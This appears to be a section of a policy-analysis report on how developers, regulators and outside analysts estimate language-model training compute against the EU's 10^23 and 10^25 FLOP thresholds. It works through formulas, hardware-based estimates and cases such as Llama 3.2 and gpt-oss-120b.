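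For a large model this hardly matters. But the K2-Horizon model sold as "3.7B" has 3.8 billion parameters without the two matrices and 5.1 billion with them, a difference of 34 percent, which is more than the Commission's margin of error. The most accurate count is 4.4 billion, which includes the output matrix because it takes the usual operations and leaves out the lookup table because it takes almost none. Some models use one shared matrix for both purposes, and for those the total is already correct.

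Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, or keep its parameters fixed while they train the rest. A frozen parameter takes 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, since the software skips the calculation of how to adjust it but still has to pass values forwards and errors backwards. Suppose a developer adds 1 billion new parameters to a frozen model of 70 billion and trains them on 100 billion tokens:

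(4 × 70 billion + 6 × 1 billion) × 100 billion = 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP

Counting only the new parameters would give 6 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly fifty times too low. The figure of 4 FLOP for frozen parameters assumes that gradients must pass back through the frozen part to reach trainable parameters. If the frozen part comes first, as when a frozen image encoder feeds a new language component, the backward pass can stop before reaching it, and the frozen parameters take only the 2 FLOP of the forward pass.

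### Long texts

Erben and colleagues tested how much leaving out attention matters by calculating the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in two ways. The short formula, which omits attention, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count that includes it gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Most of the training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5 percent used sequences of 131,000. The researchers therefore recommend the short formula in most cases, and a more detailed one if training is mainly on sequences above 100,000 tokens.

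The result depends on the model's width, which is how many values represent each token as it moves between layers. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, a model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, and attention adds 2 × layers × context × width operations per token to the forward pass, where context is the length of the text in tokens. Dividing the attention operations by the 2 FLOP per parameter gives:

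attention ÷ parameter operations = context ÷ (12 × width)

Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4 percent to the compute at a sequence length of 8,000 tokens and 67 percent at 131,000. The average, weighted by how much of the training used each length, is about 7 percent, which is close to the detailed count.

The European Commission gives a similar condition in a footnote, but it uses the wrong quantity. It calls a model large enough for the formula if its number of parameters, not its width, is well above a twelfth of the context length. This looks like a mistake, since the Commission cites Kaplan and colleagues, whose condition concerns width. Even for a context of a million tokens, a twelfth is about 83,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that, so the condition excludes none of them. For example, the smallest K2-Horizon model has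 about 900 million parameters, a width of 1,536 and a training context of 8,192 tokens. It passes the Commission's test because its number of parameters is more than a million times a twelfth of its context length, yet by the equation above attention adds 44 percent to its operations.

The largest K2-Horizon model has a width of 6,144, and its developers trained it on longer and longer sequences. The table shows the results of both calculations, using the figures in *K2-Horizon* and a count of 25.1 billion active parameters that includes the output matrix.

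| Stage | Tokens | Sequence length | 6PD (FLOP) | Attention (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15.1 trillion | 8,192 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Later training, stage 1 | 1.09 trillion | 32,768 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^22 |
| Stage 2 | 0.50 trillion | 131,072 | 7.6 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Stages 3 and 4 | 0.32 trillion | 524,288 | 4.8 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Total | 17.0 trillion | | 2.6 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^23 |

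Attention raises the total by 34 percent, to about 3.4 × 10^24, which puts the short formula just outside the Commission's 30 percent margin. Stages 3 and 4 account for less than 2 percent of the tokens but about 12 percent of the operations. The attention figures would be lower if the software blocked comparisons between separate documents in the same sequence, as many training programs do. This model is far from any threshold with or without attention, but including it could determine whether a model near 10^25 crosses that threshold.

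Some models limit how much compute attention takes over long contexts. The DeepSeek-V4 models can handle a million tokens, but many of their layers compare each token only with a selection of earlier material, up to 1,024 compressed entries in the larger model. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, lengthening the text 256-fold raises the compute needed to produce a token by only a quarter, by a measure that gives less weight to low-precision operations. A compute estimate for a long-context model therefore has to account for the type of attention as well as the sequence length. Someone who downloads the model can find the type in the configuration file and code, but usually needs the technical report for the lengths used in training.

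### Images and sound

Many image models use each parameter many times on a single picture. In a convolutional network, a small filter slides across the image and repeats the same arithmetic at every position. A typical filter layer might have 37,000 parameters. On an image of 224 by 224 positions, its forward pass takes about 3.7 billion FLOP, whereas counting each parameter once would give about 74,000. The calculation therefore needs the image size as well as the number of parameters and images. The Commission used chip hours instead for the one image generator among its examples.

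Models that handle both text and images usually convert each image into tokens first, and the component that does this adds operations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash merges nine image patches into each token, so its image component processes nine patches for every image token in D. If that component were the same size as the one in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 401 million parameters, it would perform as many operations per image token as 3.6 billion parameters in the language model. That would be a noticeable addition to the 16 billion parameters active in DeepSeek's language model.

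Speech models often cut a recording into short frames and treat each as a token. At 50 frames per second, a million hours of speech makes 180 billion frames, and training a dense model with 1 billion parameters on them once would take about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Model cards tend to list the hours of audio but not the frame rate, which a downloader can often work out from the settings supplied with the model.

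Being able to download a model helps most with unusual designs like these. Anyone who has the files, unlike someone who can only use an API, can run the model on a sample input under a profiler, a program that counts the operations in each pass. Tripling the count for a forward pass gives the count for a training pass, and multiplying that by the number of training passes gives the training compute.

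### One-bit models

Some experimental models store each parameter in a single bit. BitNet, the best-known design, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest, based on energy use, that this could reduce the formula from 6PD to as little as 0.16PD. By their numbers, one multiplication and one addition take 7.66 picojoules in an ordinary 16-bit model and 0.20 in BitNet. That is about 38 times less, and 6 divided by 38 is roughly 0.16.

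This saves energy but does not reduce the number of operations. The Commission requires providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", and an addition that uses a fraction of the energy is still one operation. The study's annex contains the same rule. Elsewhere, the study advises providers to count the operations such models actually perform. That advice is sound, but following it does not give 0.16PD. The study also describes the result as an estimate for inference, although the factor of 6 it starts from includes the backward pass.

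The error would be large. For a one-bit model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the ordinary formula gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Removing every multiplication would halve the count to 9 × 10^23. In practice the saving would be smaller, because BitNet's training keeps a high-precision copy of the parameters and calculates their adjustments with ordinary arithmetic. Using 0.16PD would give 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, below even the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

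Published figures for conventional models can be discounted in the same way. A chart in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts an eight-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a four-bit operation as a quarter. A provider could not copy such figures into an estimate for the Commission, although they are a reasonable way to compare running costs.

A provider of a one-bit model might have a better argument based on the rule's wording, which refers to floating-point precision. Some of the model's additions may use integers, and those are arguably not floating-point operations. The Commission's annex, unlike California's statute, does not mention integer operations.

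## Calculating from hardware, and comparing the two results

A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware, without knowing the number of parameters or tokens. The European Commission gives this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieved.

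Developers can use the same formula to plan a training run. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Meta reported utilisation of about 40 percent, so the cluster performed roughly 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that 6PD gives for this model would take 68 days.

Model cards often give chip hours, which combine N and L. The Commission's Model B is an image generator whose card lists 200,000 hours on A100 chips, or 7.2 × 10^8 seconds. The Commission takes 300 trillion FLOP per second as the peak speed and 50 percent as the utilisation:

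7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

It rounds this to 10^23, exactly its threshold for general-purpose models. The chip hours come from the developer and the peak speed is close to the manufacturer's figure, but the 50 percent is an assumption. At 46 percent, Model B would fall just below the threshold.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results. For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. This is slightly inaccurate when the types have different utilisation. If a developer uses 1,000 H100s at 40 percent and 1,000 A100s at 50 percent, multiplying the average speed by the average utilisation gives a total about 6 percent too high. Calculating each type separately avoids the error.

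### Peak speed depends on number format

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, so H has to be the peak speed for the format used in training.

Suppose a developer trains a model in 8-bit format for a million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. The training compute is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but an analyst who uses the 16-bit speed will get 1.4 × 10^24. Operations count equally in every format, but the chip performs twice as many per hour in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

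Developers do not always publish the number format, and outsiders then have to guess. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the research group fills gaps in its database of models, uses ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, as an example. Its developer reported only that training took roughly 2,500 days of V100 time. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company had trained the model. It also assumed 30 percent utilisation, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. MedBERT, which was trained for a week on a single V100, was harder to estimate. Its developers did not report the format or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices. Epoch AI estimates that these two unknowns could change the result by a factor of four.

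Nvidia's chip datasheets often list a second speed, twice as high, for "sparse" calculations, in which half of the parameters are zero and the chip skips them. Hardly anyone trains models this way, so the lower figure is nearly always the right one to use.

Most large training runs mix number formats. Matrix multiplications account for almost all the operations, so the provider can use the peak speed for their format and ignore the others. This doesn't work if a chip trains one model in 16-bit format while it runs another in 8-bit. For that case, Erben and colleagues recommend using the higher, 8-bit speed for everything and accepting that the estimate may be too high.

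### Utilisation has two meanings

Engineers monitor their GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip most developers train on) with software such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi, which displays a percentage called "GPU utilisation". This is the share of recent time in which the GPU was running at least one task. A GPU that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory can show nearly 100 percent utilisation while working at 40 percent of its peak speed.

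The formula uses the share of peak speed, which the Commission's annex also calls "GPU utilisation", so a provider could easily enter the utilisation figure from a monitoring tool by mistake. For Model B, a monitoring figure of 98 percent would give 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice the Commission's result.

The measure that fits the formula is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. Kempner Institute's *MFU*, the documentation for a training program, defines it as:

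U = (FLOP per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

MFU is well below 100 percent even in efficient training runs, because chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs. Its older guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, collects reported figures ranging from 25 percent for GPT-3 to 56.5 percent for LaMDA, a Google language model.

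U and L also have to cover the same period. If a developer rents chips for 60 days, loses six days to restarts, and measures 40 percent utilisation while training is running, average utilisation over the whole rental is 36 percent. Hardware failures alone usually make less difference than this. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures lowered utilisation by only 1 percent.

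Recomputation can also distort the figure. Training software normally stores each layer's results during the forward pass because the backward pass needs them. To save memory, a developer can discard these results and calculate them again later. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 6. The Commission exempts this repeated work because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, it does not make the model more capable.

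MFU excludes recomputation. A related measure, hardware FLOP utilisation, includes every operation that the chips perform, according to *Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU)*, an explainer by the software company ZeroEntropy. A provider that used hardware FLOP utilisation instead of MFU could report a total up to a third too high.

MFU has a drawback of its own, which becomes clear when its definition replaces U in the hardware formula. The number of chips and their peak speed cancel out:

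C = L × tokens per second × FLOP per token = total tokens × FLOP per token

If a provider calculates utilisation from the model's FLOP per token, the hardware calculation repeats the architecture-based one. For a simple language model, FLOP per token is 6P, so both give 6PD. If the provider has miscounted the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, both results will contain the same error. The hardware calculation is independent only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as counters on the chips or an outsider's assumption.

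### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared both methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough information. On average, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. In an older comparison of only a few models, Epoch AI found that the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7, which it summarised as agreement within a factor of two.

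The newer study also reports an R² of 0.897. R² measures how closely points follow a fitted line, and 1 is a perfect fit. This mainly shows that models with a high estimate by one method also have a high estimate by the other. R² would be 1 even if every hardware estimate were exactly double the other estimate.

The standard deviation is more informative because it is large for an average of 1.4. If the researchers always divided the larger estimate by the smaller, no ratio could be below 1, and a spread this wide would require the two estimates for at least one model to differ by a factor of about 2.5 or more. Most pairs of estimates would then differ by less than the average, and a few by much more.

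The comparison probably makes the methods look more independent than they are. Where a developer had published its MFU, the hardware estimate already depended on a count of operations. The study does not separate these models from any whose utilisation the researchers had to assume. Developers rarely publish utilisation figures. In a separate analysis of growth in training compute, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

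Specialists disagree about which method is better. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually require an assumption about utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum considers both methods valid but calls counting more precise. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation. They argue that it is simple, works for any training technique, and lets developers keep their architecture and training methods secret.

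The hardware method suits a rule that counts everything the chips did, but the Commission's definition has many exemptions. Chip hours may include exempt work, such as evaluations, which the formula cannot separate out. The formula also misses work on other companies' hardware, such as generating synthetic data that a developer buys through an API. Erben and colleagues accept that only the architecture-based method, which counts operations, is detailed enough if the law treats techniques differently. The Commission's rules do, so that method is the better main one, with the hardware figure used to check for work missing from the count.

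### The 30 percent margin

The Commission's margin of error is 30 percent of the figure the provider reports. The provider should also document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty.

For an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin is 2.4 × 10^24, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The top of this range is above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the range includes the threshold.

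The annex doesn't specify whether the provider should compare the threshold with its estimate or with the top of the range. The estimate seems the natural choice, since using the top of the range would in effect lower the threshold to 7.7 × 10^24. If the estimate is used, a provider with an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 can treat its model as below the threshold, although the model's actual compute may be above it.

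The average gap between the two methods is close to the limit of this margin. Suppose one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other gives 1.4 times as much, 1.12 × 10^25. If the provider reports the lower figure and the higher one is correct, the error is 40 percent of the reported figure, which is outside the margin. If it reports the higher figure and the lower one is correct, the error is 29 percent, which is just inside. Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, it allows slightly larger overestimates than underestimates.

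Error in the assumed utilisation can easily use up the whole margin. If a provider assumes 50 percent, as the Commission does in its examples, the estimate is accurate enough only if the true utilisation is between 35 and 65 percent. Much of Epoch AI's typical range lies in that band, but its lower end is below it. Assuming 40 percent would be safer, because the margin would then cover utilisation from 28 to 52 percent, but it would also lower the Commission's figure for Model B to 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold.

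Outsiders can rarely estimate training compute to within 30 percent. Epoch AI grades its own estimates on three levels of confidence, and even the highest, "Confident", allows for an error of up to a factor of three. A provider can do much better because it has training logs, but someone who knows only the chip hours on a model card cannot.

### Model H and a tenfold gap

The Commission's Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters, and its card lists 370,000 hours on H100 chips. With the assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the calculation is:

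370,000 × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives the result as 6.5 × 10^23. It doesn't name Model H, but this is almost certainly the model described in Meta's September 2024 model card, *Llama-3.2-1B*. The card matches the Commission's details, listing 370,000 hours on the same version of the H100 for a language model with 1.23 billion parameters.

Meta also gives a token count, which the Commission did not use: "up to" 9 trillion. The architecture-based formula then gives:

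6 × 1.23 billion × 9 trillion = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the 10^23 threshold. Model H has the highest training compute of the Commission's eight examples by the hardware method, but the lowest by the other method.

The same card covers a larger model, Llama 3.2 3B, so both calculations are possible for that one too.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
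|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.23 billion | 3.21 billion |
| Training tokens | Up to 9 trillion | Up to 9 trillion |
| H100 hours | 370,000 | 460,000 |
| 6PD | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Hardware formula at 50 percent utilisation | 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Utilisation at which the two results agree | 5 percent | 11 percent |

Low utilisation could explain the gap for the smaller model only if the chips ran at about 5 percent of their peak speed, which would be very low for a company with Meta's experience. Epoch AI's older guide also suggests assuming higher utilisation for small models than for large ones, because less data has to move between chips. Any utilisation above about 8 percent would put the hardware figure over 10^23.

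Another possible explanation is distillation, since Meta trained the small models partly to imitate the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Running both teacher models takes about 156 billion FLOP per token, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP for all 9 trillion tokens. That is more than the chips could have performed in 370,000 hours at their full 16-bit speed, so the teachers probably did not process all the text in that time.

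Meta separately records 86,000 hours for generating the teachers' outputs. Its total of 916,000 hours is the sum of 370,000, 460,000 and 86,000, so the 370,000 does not seem to include the teachers' hours. The teachers could still matter if Meta also ran them during training, but nothing on the card indicates that it did.

Meta also used pruning, which means cutting parts out of a larger model to make a smaller one. If the network was larger during part of the training, 6PD with the final parameter count underestimates the training compute. This may account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. To explain the whole gap at 50 percent utilisation, the network would have needed an average of 12 billion parameters over all 9 trillion tokens, which is ten times the size of the finished model and larger than the smaller of its two teachers.

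Long training sequences do not explain the gap either. The model's configuration file gives 16 layers and a width of 2,048. Even under the Kempner Institute's formula for FLOP per token, which includes a generous allowance for attention, every training sequence would have to be about 167,000 tokens long to close the gap, and the model accepts only 128,000. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention would add 44 percent, bringing the total to 9.5 × 10^22, still just below the threshold.

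The larger model has 2.6 times as many parameters as the smaller one but took only 1.24 times as many chip hours to train. If each run used a fixed number of hours plus hours proportional to the number of parameters, the fixed part would be about 314,000 hours, or 85 percent of the smaller model's total. The remaining hours would mean a utilisation of 33 percent, which is quite normal.

This suggests that most of the recorded time went into something that did not depend on the size of the finished model. For example, the chips might have been waiting for the teachers' stored outputs, which would add nothing to training compute, or training a larger network before pruning, which could add a lot. But a straight line fits any two points, and Meta may have organised the two runs differently, so this is only a reason to ask Meta for its logs.

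The compute used to generate the teachers' outputs could put the smaller model over the 10^23 FLOP threshold, even though it doesn't explain the gap. At 50 percent utilisation, the 86,000 hours correspond to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the 6PD figure for the smaller model. If just a quarter of that is attributable to the smaller model and counts towards the threshold, the model's total passes 10^23. The Commission's narrow definition applies to this threshold, and the annex doesn't specify whether that definition includes running a teacher.

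For the model's own parameter updates, 6.6 × 10^22 is the better-supported figure because it comes from numbers that Meta published, while the Commission's figure depends on an assumed utilisation of 50 percent. This affects the Commission's case for its threshold only slightly. The Commission chose 10^23 as typical for models with about a billion parameters, but its two examples with a stated size of 1 billion, Models B and H, are the two that rely on the assumed utilisation. Five of the other six models are above 10^23 by the architecture-based formula, so the threshold still has reasonable support.

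### Averaging the two figures

Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both figures, and that regulators compare the average with the threshold. Regulators could also treat a large gap as a reason to investigate. In their main text, the researchers use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. In their annex, they recommend the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower figure. For Model H, the results are:

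- Geometric mean: √(6.6 × 10^22 × 6.5 × 10^23) = 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP
- Harmonic mean: 2 ÷ (1 ÷ (6.6 × 10^22) + 1 ÷ (6.5 × 10^23)) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Both averages are above 10^23, although the better-supported of the two estimates is below it.

The harmonic mean in the annex is probably a slip, because the researchers give no reason for using it. They do explain that the geometric mean suits figures that differ by a ratio and favours neither method. For most models, the choice would make little difference. If the two estimates are 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 9.5 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24. But if the estimates are 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, which is below it.

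The harmonic mean would also be easier to exploit than the geometric mean, which rises without limit as the higher estimate rises. The harmonic mean is always less than twice the lower estimate, so a provider with one estimate below 5 × 10^24 would stay under the systemic-risk threshold however high the other was.

Erben and colleagues say that the geometric mean reduces the average difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18. They round this up to get their 20 percent allowance for minor techniques. But 1.18 is only the factor between each estimate and the geometric mean of the two. It doesn't measure how far that mean is from the true figure, which could be higher or lower than both estimates.

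Averaging improves accuracy when two methods make independent errors of similar size. If a provider calculates utilisation from its own count of operations, the errors are not independent. If it assumes a utilisation, as the Commission did for Model H, one figure may be much worse than the other, and the average would then be less accurate than the better figure. Requiring the provider to explain any large gap and correct whichever figure is wrong would be more useful than averaging.

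The researchers argue that thresholds work on a scale of powers of ten, so even a factor of two matters little. That is fair for a model far from a threshold, but for one close to 10^25, a factor of two can decide whether the systemic-risk duties apply.

The Commission did not adopt the proposal. Its guidelines let a provider choose one method and report one figure without calculating the other.

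## Estimating or checking a figure from outside

A provider that reports a figure to the European Commission has training logs to support it. A regulator or researcher who downloads the model has only what the developer chose to publish and the model's files, which don't include token counts or chip hours.

The parameter count alone is enough to show that the training runs of many models are probably below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, a model trained on 50 trillion tokens reaches the threshold only if it has at least 33 billion active parameters. Fifty trillion is a generous allowance (DeepSeek reports 45 trillion for V4.1-Flash), so the training run of a model with fewer active parameters is probably below the threshold. Anyone can make this check within minutes of downloading a model, but not for an API model whose size is secret.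 The check leaves out the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which could take the cumulative total of even an 8-billion-parameter model over the threshold.

### Chip hours, energy and clusters

For larger models, the quickest way to estimate training compute is from published chip hours. If the true utilisation lies in Epoch AI's typical range, assuming 40 percent makes the estimate wrong by at most a third. If the number format is unknown, a wrong guess can double or halve the estimate. The hours may also cover more or less than the final training run, and this is seldom clear from the model card.

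Energy use is another way to work out chip hours. Epoch AI estimates the power draw of a training cluster with this formula:

power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Multiplying by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by 1.08 for cooling and other building loads, gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit format, an H100 performs roughly 10^18 FLOP for each kilowatt-hour the building uses. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 10 million kilowatt-hours.

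One developer, AI21 Labs, has published enough to test this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of AI companies, records that AI21 disclosed both its training compute, 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and its energy use, 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, in 2024. If the chips were H100s, the energy figures give 5.9 × 10^23 to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a range that includes the disclosed compute. If they were A100s, which draw up to 400 watts, the result is only 3.3 × 10^23 to 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An analyst who doesn't know the type of chip could therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of two. The match for H100s may also mean little, because a developer can calculate its energy use from its chip hours instead of reading a meter, in which case both disclosures would rest on the same records.

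When a developer publishes nothing, analysts can start from the cluster it probably used. For one OpenAI training run, Epoch AI looked at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Using satellite images and a third party's figures, it estimated that the site held between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. It also estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two low figures gives 86 million chip hours, and the two high ones give 396 million. At 40 percent utilisation, that is 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This range assumes that the whole cluster worked on one model throughout.

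Cluster maps are less useful near the EU's threshold. About 3,300 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, and a cluster that size is much harder to spot than the one in Arizona. The revoked US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s. A developer could have stayed far below that reporting threshold and still trained a model with systemic risk under EU law.

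### Working backwards from benchmark scores

Analysts can also estimate compute from how well a model performs. Epoch AI uses this method when details of the model and its hardware are scarce. It collects models with known training compute and their scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. To check the fit, it leaves out some results and sees whether the estimates remain reasonable. It then combines the answer with anything else it knows about the developer's hardware.

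An S-shaped curve is steep in the middle and flat near the top, so the method works badly for models that score close to the maximum on a test. Suppose ten times as much compute raises a score from 50 to 88 percent. Then going from 50 to 52 percent takes about 10 percent more compute, while going from 95 to 97 percent takes about 85 percent more. Random variation of a point or two therefore makes the estimate unreliable at high scores, though it has little effect near 50 percent. Using many benchmarks helps, especially if some are still hard for the model.

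The method also assumes that the unknown model gained about as much ability per unit of compute as the models used to fit the curves. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI limited the comparison to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Distillation breaks this assumption because a student's scores also reflect the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT came close to its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the compute, so an analyst who knew only its scores could have overestimated its training compute about thirtyfold.

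Reasoning training causes a different problem, because the score depends on how long the model works on each answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models with low, medium and high reasoning settings. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the larger model scored 50.4 percent at the low setting and 92.5 percent at the high one, without tools. On the curve in the example above, that improvement would look like an eighteenfold increase in training compute, even though the model's parameters were identical in both tests.

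The same card includes a case where the method would rank two models in the wrong order. With tools and the high setting, gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7 percent on AIME 2025 and gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9 percent, although the larger model took almost ten times as many chip hours to train. Tests of broad knowledge are less misleading. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the larger model scored 90.0 percent and the smaller one 85.3 percent.

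Large developers now put much of their effort into reasoning and other post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training. A newer flagship model therefore doesn't always use more training compute than the one before it. Curves fitted only to reasoning models would help, but few data points are available. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study in 2025, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods and compute.

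Distillation and reasoning training both tend to make compute estimates based on benchmark scores too high. A regulator who uses these scores to look for undeclared training runs will therefore get more false alarms than missed cases, unless a developer deliberately makes its model do badly on the tests. So the method is reasonable for choosing which models to ask about, but much too weak to show that a provider crossed a threshold.

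### What an outside estimate is worth

Epoch AI's database is the largest public collection of such estimates, covering over 3,700 models in November 2026, according to the organization's *AI scaling* page. Each of its three confidence grades corresponds to a 90 percent confidence interval. The table shows which estimates are too uncertain to establish whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP. The first row gives the Commission's margin for providers for comparison.

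| Source of estimate | Possible error | Typical case | Estimates that leave the 10^25 question open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 30 percent | Training logs | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, "Confident" | Factor of 3 | Developer publishes everything except utilisation | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, "Likely" | Factor of 10 | Number format also unknown | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, "Speculative" | Factor of 31 | Training time and hardware are guesses | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

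GPT-4 is in the last group because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports of its hardware and training time. The grade reflects the least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. A downloaded model can therefore have an exact parameter count and still get a low grade because its dataset size is unknown.

Epoch AI also counts compute slightly differently from the Commission. Its main figure includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that a developer builds on, but it records fine-tuning in a separate column, whereas the Commission includes fine-tuning in its cumulative total. A database entry just below 10^25 is therefore weak evidence that a model is below the legal threshold, even if the estimate is exact.

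### The case of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, with enough information for half of each calculation. The model is a mixture of experts with 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.13 billion are active for each token. The active count includes the output matrix and leaves out the lookup table, which is correct for the architecture-based formula. OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100 hours for the training run but describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens".

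With the Commission's usual assumption of 50 percent utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

2.1 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.5 = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

If the architecture-based formula is also right, dividing this by six times the active parameters should give the number of tokens:

3.7 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 5.13 billion) = 121 trillion tokens

This token count is nearly three times the 45 trillion that DeepSeek reports for V4.1-Flash. It is possible, because the count includes repeats, and a developer could train on 15 trillion tokens eight times. But errors in the other inputs carry over into a token count calculated this way, and several of those inputs are uncertain.

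| Change to the calculation | Implied tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 121 trillion |
| Utilisation of 30 percent | 73 trillion |
| The 50 percent includes recomputation to save memory | 91 trillion |
| Attention included, with sequences of 8,192 tokens | 108 trillion |
| Training in 8-bit format | 243 trillion |

None of these changes alone brings the figure down to 45 trillion tokens. That would take a utilisation of about 19 percent, just below the range that Erben and colleagues give for language models. A sparse model might well run that inefficiently, because it does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves between chips.

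The 2.1 million hours may also include work other than pre-training. OpenAI lists them under the heading "Pretraining" but says the training run needed them "to complete". After pre-training, OpenAI trained the model to reason, using methods similar to those it used for o3. Reinforcement learning of this kind involves generating long answers, which takes many chip hours for relatively few operations. If the hours include that stage, pre-training used fewer operations and fewer tokens than calculated.

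The smaller model's training hours make the larger model's harder to explain. The smaller model has 3.61 billion active parameters, and "almost 10x fewer" hours means slightly more than 210,000. The same calculation gives about 17 trillion tokens, which is quite ordinary. If both models had processed the same text with equal efficiency, the larger would have needed only 1.4 times as many hours. Low utilisation could explain the whole difference only if the larger model ran at about 7 percent of peak speed. It seems more likely that OpenAI trained the two models differently. It may have used far more text for the larger one, or a short cut such as distillation for the smaller one, but the model card does not include enough information to tell which.

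So the figure of 121 trillion is of little use as an estimate of the training data, but it is a sign that at least one assumption may be badly wrong. It also gives a regulator reason to ask for the token count, the number format and the stages that the hours cover.

The chip hours still set an upper limit on the run's compute. Even at 100 percent utilisation, the H100s could have performed only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit format. In 8-bit format, they would have needed 67 percent utilisation to reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, which is higher than developers normally achieve. The recorded run was therefore almost certainly below that threshold. It was also well above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, since it would have fallen short only if utilisation was near 1 percent. Some doubt remains about work outside those hours, such as using larger OpenAI models to write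 private training data. Any compute used for this would count towards the cumulative total, but the card gives no figure for it.

### How much developers disclose

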